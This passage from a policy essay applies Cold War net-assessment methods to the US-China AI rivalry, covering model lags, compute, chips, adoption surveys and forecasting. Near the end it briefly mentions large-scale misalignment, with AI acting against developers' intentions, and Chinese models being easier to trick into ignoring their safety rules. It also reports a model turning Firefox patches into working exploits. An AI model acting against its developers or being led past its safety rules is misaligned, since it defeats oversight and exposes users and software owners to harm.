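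They discuss four sources of power in AI: data, skilled people, compute and organisations that can adapt. They expect organisational change to be difficult, and recall that President Eisenhower had to press the US Air Force to accept long-range missiles when it preferred bombers. Their framework, written the year before ChatGPT appeared, helps an assessor decide what to compare. They present it as a first step and do not judge the balance between the two countries.

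Owen Daniels, in a paper that won the first Andrew W. Marshall Paper Prize, asks whether AI is producing a new revolution in military affairs. He looks for four elements of such a revolution in American and Chinese military AI: new technology, new military systems, new ways of fighting and changes in organisation. He finds that in the near term AI is more likely to complete the older revolution, which joined long-range sensors to precision weapons, than to start another. His paper is closer to a net assessment than the other two because it applies the same test to both militaries. Its weakness is that observers may not recognise a new way of fighting until they see it in a war, as with German tanks in 1940, so a finding that no revolution has begun could go unchallenged for years.

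### Whether to compete at all

These writers mostly take the contest with China as given. *Surviving and Shaping Long-Term Competitions*, an online essay written partly for philanthropists, covers more of the method and also considers whether rivals could avoid or limit a competition. It proposes studying AI developers much as Marshall studied the Soviet services, by asking which teams have influence, what rewards them and how they make decisions. It also recommends tracking chip production and the supply of skilled researchers over long periods.

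The essay recommends competitive strategies only against opponents who cannot be won over and whose weaknesses are lasting and predictable. Against a rival that adapts quickly, it suggests improving one's own ability to change course instead. DeepSeek's response to the chip shortage suggests that at least some Chinese developers can adapt this quickly. The essay also warns that imposing costs on a rival can feed dangerous arms races, and that American pressure that played on Soviet fears of surprise attack may have made accidental nuclear war more likely.

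Several recent works do not mention Marshall but examine what each country is trying to win. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting that the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, and China as betting on widespread adoption and on AI in physical systems. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* argues that winning the race guarantees no benefit, and describes six ways of converting a lead into benefits such as profit or military victory. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* sets out how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI develops. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, Colin Kahl rejects the idea of a single finish line, which he attributes to the Trump administration's AI action plan of July 2025. If the two governments want different things from AI, each could reach its own goal, which a ranking of models would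 not show.

Other writers use "net assessment" loosely to mean an overall opinion. *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025), a study of how to deter China from war, uses the sentence "Our net assessment is hopeful" to introduce a view of what the United States can achieve with allies and private industry. The study examines both countries' prospects in a war, but the phrase alone does not indicate whether it uses Marshall's method.

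### Who should do the work

In 2023 CNAS called for a net assessment of China's military AI, a subject that would suit a defence office. Chilukuri's *Mind the Gap* (2024) proposed a separate Office of Technology Net Assessment. In Lawfare, he praised ONA's studies of technology but thought its military focus too narrow, since technology also affects economic security. Technology was also one of many subjects competing for ONA's attention. He cited semiconductors, 5G mobile networks and biotechnology as fields where the US government's long-term analysis had fallen short. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, made a similar case for comparing national technological capabilities, with China's ambitions in mind, in *Science and Technology Net Assessment and Competitive Strategy* (2023).

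The proposals that draw on Marshall or his method differ in scope and purpose:

| Proposal | What it compares | Period | Who does the work | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hudson | US and Chinese innovation systems | At least the past decade, then long-term trends | Analysts who know the industries well | Deliberately left open |
| Alliance for Securing Democracy | Strengths and weaknesses of democracies and their rivals in AI | Long term | The United States and its allies | Joint AI policy |
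| Daniels and Chang | Sources of national power before and after AI | Decades | Outside researchers | US investments and alliances |
| Owen Daniels | US and Chinese military AI | Near term | An outside researcher | How to judge the military competition |
| *Surviving and Shaping Long-Term Competitions* | Rival states, companies or coalitions | Decades | A team from many professions | Whether to compete or cooperate |
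| Chilukuri | US and rival positions in technology | Long term | A new government office | Technology and economic security policy |

The dispute over where to put this work goes back to Marshall's move from the National Security Council to the Pentagon. An Office of Technology Net Assessment would regain some of the national remit that his first group had. But a small new office would depend on larger agencies for information and have little to offer them in return.

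A defence office is best placed to assess military AI because it can combine secret intelligence on Chinese forces with American war plans, which few outsiders see. Its advantage is smaller in commercial AI, where companies hold the details of what their models cost, who uses them and what they plan to release next.

Outside researchers can publish their reasoning, which would answer the complaint that nobody can audit ONA's record. The National Network for Critical Technology Assessment's *A Vision for the Future* describes a non-governmental body that would help Congress and federal agencies evaluate technology. To survive, it would have to earn policymakers' trust and find needs they could not meet elsewhere. That can be hard. Congress stopped funding its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, after the office had produced respected studies for two decades.

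AI companies could also do net assessment, as James Baker's move from ONA to Anthropic illustrates. They know the technology better than any government office. But an American developer has a commercial interest in how Washington sees Chinese competition, so someone without that interest needs to check its assessments.

No Office of Technology Net Assessment appears to exist as of late 2026, and the Pentagon's office is weaker than when Chilukuri wrote. Splitting the subject between a defence office and a civilian one would be easiest to set up, but it could keep secrets from the analysts who need them, as happened with the Soviet bombers' engine problems. Whoever leads an AI assessment will need access to both classified intelligence and company data.

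## Applying the steps to the AI competition, and where they strain

Few of these proposals follow the method through to a judgement. There is enough public evidence to attempt a short answer to how AI is likely to change the balance of power between the United States and China over the ten years to 2036. The answer below illustrates the method and is not an official finding. An analyst with secret intelligence might reach a different answer.

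### Capability counts

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open-weight model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

The gap looks twice as large in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that the best open-weight model scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

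The two figures are compatible because they cover different skills and different models. The leader in Epoch's comparison was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Moonshot did not publish Kimi's weights until November. The lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and a lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The choice of test matters too. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. A likely reason is that developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to questions they can see.

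A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability if the leaders are improving quickly. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that on 23 October Kimi scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, three points below the best model. Six weeks later, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind. Stronger closed models had come out in the meantime, though the index's tests also change from one version to the next.

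None of this exactly measures China against the United States. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind by Raschka's count, so part of the gap is between open and closed models, regardless of country. Developers in both countries may also have stronger unreleased models.

### Trends and asymmetries

The gap in cybersecurity had been narrowing. The UK's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months for two recent Chinese models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). That trend may not last, because in November 2026 the US government and American developers moved against three things that had helped Chinese companies keep up: smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a better one (Parekh 2026, *AI: China's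 Growing US Tech Eclipse*). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that the general lag could grow to as much as nine months.

Compute is the widest asymmetry. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, and their share had fallen. Five American companies owned 71 per cent.

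Smuggling makes the Chinese figure doubtful. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100, the Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit of capacity, needs around 1.4 kilowatts once servers and cooling are included, so 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly a million of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, which makes China's estimated 5 per cent share about 860,000. If Epoch's count missed all the smuggled chips, China's true holdings could be twice the estimate. They would still be only about a tenth of the world's total, so the error would not reverse the asymmetry.

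Chinese chipmaking could narrow the US lead in compute. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, combine chip performance with the number of chips and find that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. They expect big improvements by 2030 but think Huawei is unlikely to catch up. Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that domestic chips took nearly 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90 per cent or more before 2023. He thinks export controls slow China now but may speed up its chip industry later. Over ten years, the controls could therefore help the United States first and hurt it afterwards.

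**Investment.** Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. By Chan's count in April, the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, and they have since raised that amount. The boom also exposes the United States to a crash. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calculates that, excluding spending on information-processing equipment and software, American output grew by only 0.1 per cent in the first half of 2025.

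**Energy.** China generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States in 2023, and it added over 540 gigawatts of capacity in 2025. American developers increasingly warn that power shortages are delaying their data centres. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by wiring many of them together, which uses more power for the same work, so cheap, plentiful electricity offsets part of China's disadvantage in chips. Scoring chips and power separately would hide how the two asymmetries interact.

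**Diffusion.** It is often said that America invents and China adopts, but the surveys CSIS collected do not agree on who is ahead:

| Survey | Who uses AI | China | United States | Chinese rate divided by US rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% | 1.28 |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations in Greater China and North America | 56% | 57% | 0.98 |
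| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people | 15.4% | 26.3% | 0.59 |

The surveys ask different people about different things. A company counts as a user if one department has a chatbot; SAS found the United States slightly ahead in fully implementing AI. Microsoft's lower rate for China still implies about 150 million users there, against 58 million in the United States, because China has more people. Physical equipment is easier to count. China had just over two million factory robots in 2024 and the United States about 394,000, but most factory robots do not run on anything like a frontier model. American companies dominate cloud computing, which makes it easier to deliver new AI tools to offices.

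Public evidence is thinnest on military adoption. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), by researchers at CSET, describes Beijing's military push. CSET has analysed 2,857 Chinese contract notices for AI-related defence work from 2023 and 2024, along with thousands of requests for proposals. These notices and requests show what the Chinese military wants and buys, but not whether its units can use it. On the American side, Singh's *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (2026) quotes a January 2026 order to become an "AI-first" force, but the order, which came with a classified annex, isn't evidence of adoption either.

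A RAND report, summarised in *Burdette* (2026) from the MIT Security Studies Program, advises the US military to use AI in ways that exploit mass, deception, cyber resilience and mission command. Mission command means letting junior commanders decide how to carry out an order, which may suit American forces better than Chinese ones, since the Communist Party controls the latter closely. But mass may favour China, which can build far more drones.

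### Organisations and aims

Marshall's warning against treating a government as one planner applies well to China. *Red Lines* (2026), an assessment of security risks, counts at least seven capable Chinese developers and says they price their systems to undercut American rivals. These developers also compete with each other. CSIS explains that Chinese industrial policy usually supports a whole sector, and that 80 per cent of the competition for support is local. This reduces profits. In electric vehicles, total profits fell by a third between 2017 and 2024 while the industry became a formidable exporter.

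AI could follow the same path. A price war spreads models quickly, at home and abroad, but leaves developers less money for chips. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-run gap between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue pays for the next round of investment. If that is right, the price war helps China spread its models but holds back its frontier development.

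The two governments' official aims overlap more than the usual contrast suggests. The American AI Action Plan, quoted in Lawfare, says that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". China's 2017 AI plan also aimed for leadership, setting the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. China's "AI Plus" guideline of August 2025 stresses use, and calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

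Specialists disagree about whether Beijing is also pursuing AGI. Chan says that it is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* (2025) argues that China sees robots and other physical systems partly as a path to AGI, different from the large language models that American companies favour. CNAS takes a middle position, that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not yet guide the whole effort. If CSET is right, an American analyst who watches only language models could miss a Chinese advance towards AGI.

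### From a lead to a benefit

In *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, Andrew Lohn of CSET describes how a country develops and deploys AI, gains a specific competitive advantage from it, and turns that advantage into the benefit it wants. Each step can fail. Depending on the task, an AI advantage may be decisive, substantial, negligible or even counterproductive. Other bottlenecks and an adversary's countermeasures limit the decisive cases, and Lohn warns that the lead itself may be too small and brief to produce many of them. The last step requires a "theory of victory", a plan for succeeding while the rival tries to prevent it. One such plan is to deny the rival what it needs, and another is to cooperate for shared gains.

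In cybersecurity, a lead in AI can matter less than the speed of patching. A country whose models find software flaws six months early can repair its own systems first, but only if its companies install the repairs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3, a model well behind the frontier, turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

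A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how adoption can outweigh capability. Suppose a country's benefit from AI is the capability of its models multiplied by the share of the economy that uses them. Country A has capability 100 and 20 per cent adoption, which gives 20. Country B has capability 90 and 30 per cent adoption, which gives 27, so B leads despite its weaker models. If B's adoption is actually only 20 per cent, its benefit is 18 and it trails. B matches A when its adoption is 20 divided by 90, or about 22.2 per cent.

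B therefore needs an adoption rate about 1.11 times A's. Of the three surveys above, only SAS's, with a ratio of 1.28, would put China ahead on these assumptions, while McKinsey's and Microsoft's would put it behind. The result depends on which survey is used, and a more precise benchmark score would not change that.

Another weakness of the formula is that benchmark points have no natural zero. If a different index subtracted 50 from both capability scores, A would have 50 to B's 40, and B's break-even adoption rate would rise to 25 per cent. At 24 per cent adoption, B would lead on the first scale and trail on the second, even though neither country had changed.

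Multiplication also leaves out thresholds. If a task requires capability of 95, B gains nothing from that task, however widely it deploys its models. The calculation also leaves out the size of each economy and the difference between drafting emails and running a factory. It assumes the countries are separate, when B's companies may be using A's models and A may be about to restrict B's access to chips.

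Until about 2030, AI will probably favour the United States in work that needs the most capable models or a great deal of compute, such as scientific research, software and cyber operations. China is better placed where AI has to work through factories, robots and power grids. After that, the balance depends mainly on whether China can make advanced chips in large numbers and whether AI speeds up AI research enough for a small lead to grow. Marshall's limit of four or five years for confident forecasts seems too long for AI.

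### Where the method strains

A ten-year assessment is hard to make in a field where a model can fall from near the top to well behind in six weeks. A net assessor can base the long-range judgement on power stations, chip factories and military organisations, which still take years to change, and update the model rankings frequently. This approach works as long as those things keep changing slowly. If AI begins to design chips and run laboratories much faster than people can, past rates of change will be a poor guide, so the assessment needs a separate scenario for that case.

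Private companies make many of the decisions that governments made in the Cold War. The five American companies with 71 per cent of the compute choose where to build, what to release and whom to serve. Marshall's interest in organisations applies quite easily to firms, which also have budgets, habits and internal rivals. But the Soviet air defence service kept its preferences for decades, and some of today's AI developers may not exist in 2036. It's safer to study the incentives any successor would face, such as the need for revenue, than the preferences of one company.

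Open-weight models undermine the idea that each country has its own stock of AI. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, so some of the AI adoption in America depends on Chinese models. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI sees "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" in open-weight releases, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. An analyst can still compare what each side can do with models that everyone has, since compute, skilled staff and good data differ between countries. That comparison covers the two rivals but mostly leaves out criminals and third countries, who gain from the same releases.

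Secrecy also makes the competition hard to assess. Outsiders can test released models and count chips, but they cannot see unreleased models, which a company could use for months before anyone else knew of them. Singh goes a little too far in arguing that nobody outside the AI labs can measure who is winning, and that the numbers come from people who profit from them. An assessor can give a range and check whether the conclusion holds at both ends, as it did for the smuggled chips but not for adoption.

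A more serious objection is that assessing a rivalry can help create one. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won lucrative contracts. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Some of that increase may have been justified, but the people arguing for it stood to gain from it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States obtained an overwhelming advantage.

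A good net assessment should cover that question too, and it could show that a move meant to secure a lead would provoke a dangerous response. But the method doesn't guarantee this, because an office whose purpose is to study a competitor will rarely conclude that the competition is a mistake.

Net assessment can miss the danger of losing control over AI because it focuses on the relative balance between the two countries. CNAS includes large-scale misalignment, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions, among five ways AGI could affect the two countries' power. If an accident halves the strength of both countries, from 100 and 90 to 50 and 45, the ratio stays the same. An assessor can record shared dangers separately and ask how each policy affects both those dangers and the balance. A rule that slows American developers might narrow their lead while making a disaster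 less likely, and a single number cannot determine whether that tradeoff is worthwhile.

The United States and China can cooperate on such dangers while remaining rivals. Chan recommends common safety protocols and channels for sharing information about suspicious use, partly because Chinese models have proved easier to trick into ignoring their safety rules. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

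### Working without classified access

An outside analyst can begin by writing down rival hypotheses and what each one predicts. If America's compute lead compounds, the lag in Chinese models should widen over the next two or three years, and the newest American models should do kinds of work that older ones cannot. If China instead remains a close follower and gains more from using AI, the lag should stay short despite the November restrictions, and Chinese factories should show productivity gains that similar factories elsewhere do not. A widening lag and fast Chinese productivity growth would count against both hypotheses and suggest that the frontier matters less to national power than either government assumes.

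Forecasts need dates so that readers can check them. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* named a day, and on that day Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. The prediction was wrong, but readers can see by how much, which they can't do with most published views on the AI race. A useful forecast for this assessment might be that on 31 December 2028 the best publicly available Chinese model will trail the best American one by more than nine months on Raschka's measure. The analyst should attach a probability and not change the wording afterwards.

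It also helps to name in advance the evidence that would change the judgement. The clearest sign that America's compute advantage would shrink would be commercial production on a Chinese-built extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the tool used to make the most advanced chips. Chan reports that a prototype exists but that commercial use is probably years away. For diffusion, the most valuable evidence would be a single annual survey of similar firms in both countries, using the same questions.

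Much of the raw material is public. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database of estimated AI chip locations, based on customs and production records, and a study of a Huawei data centre. Anyone who reads Chinese can also consult Chinese military tenders, though Beijing could stop publishing them. If it does, the analyst should note the date and widen the range of the estimate, because a missing tender is not evidence that the Chinese military has stopped buying.
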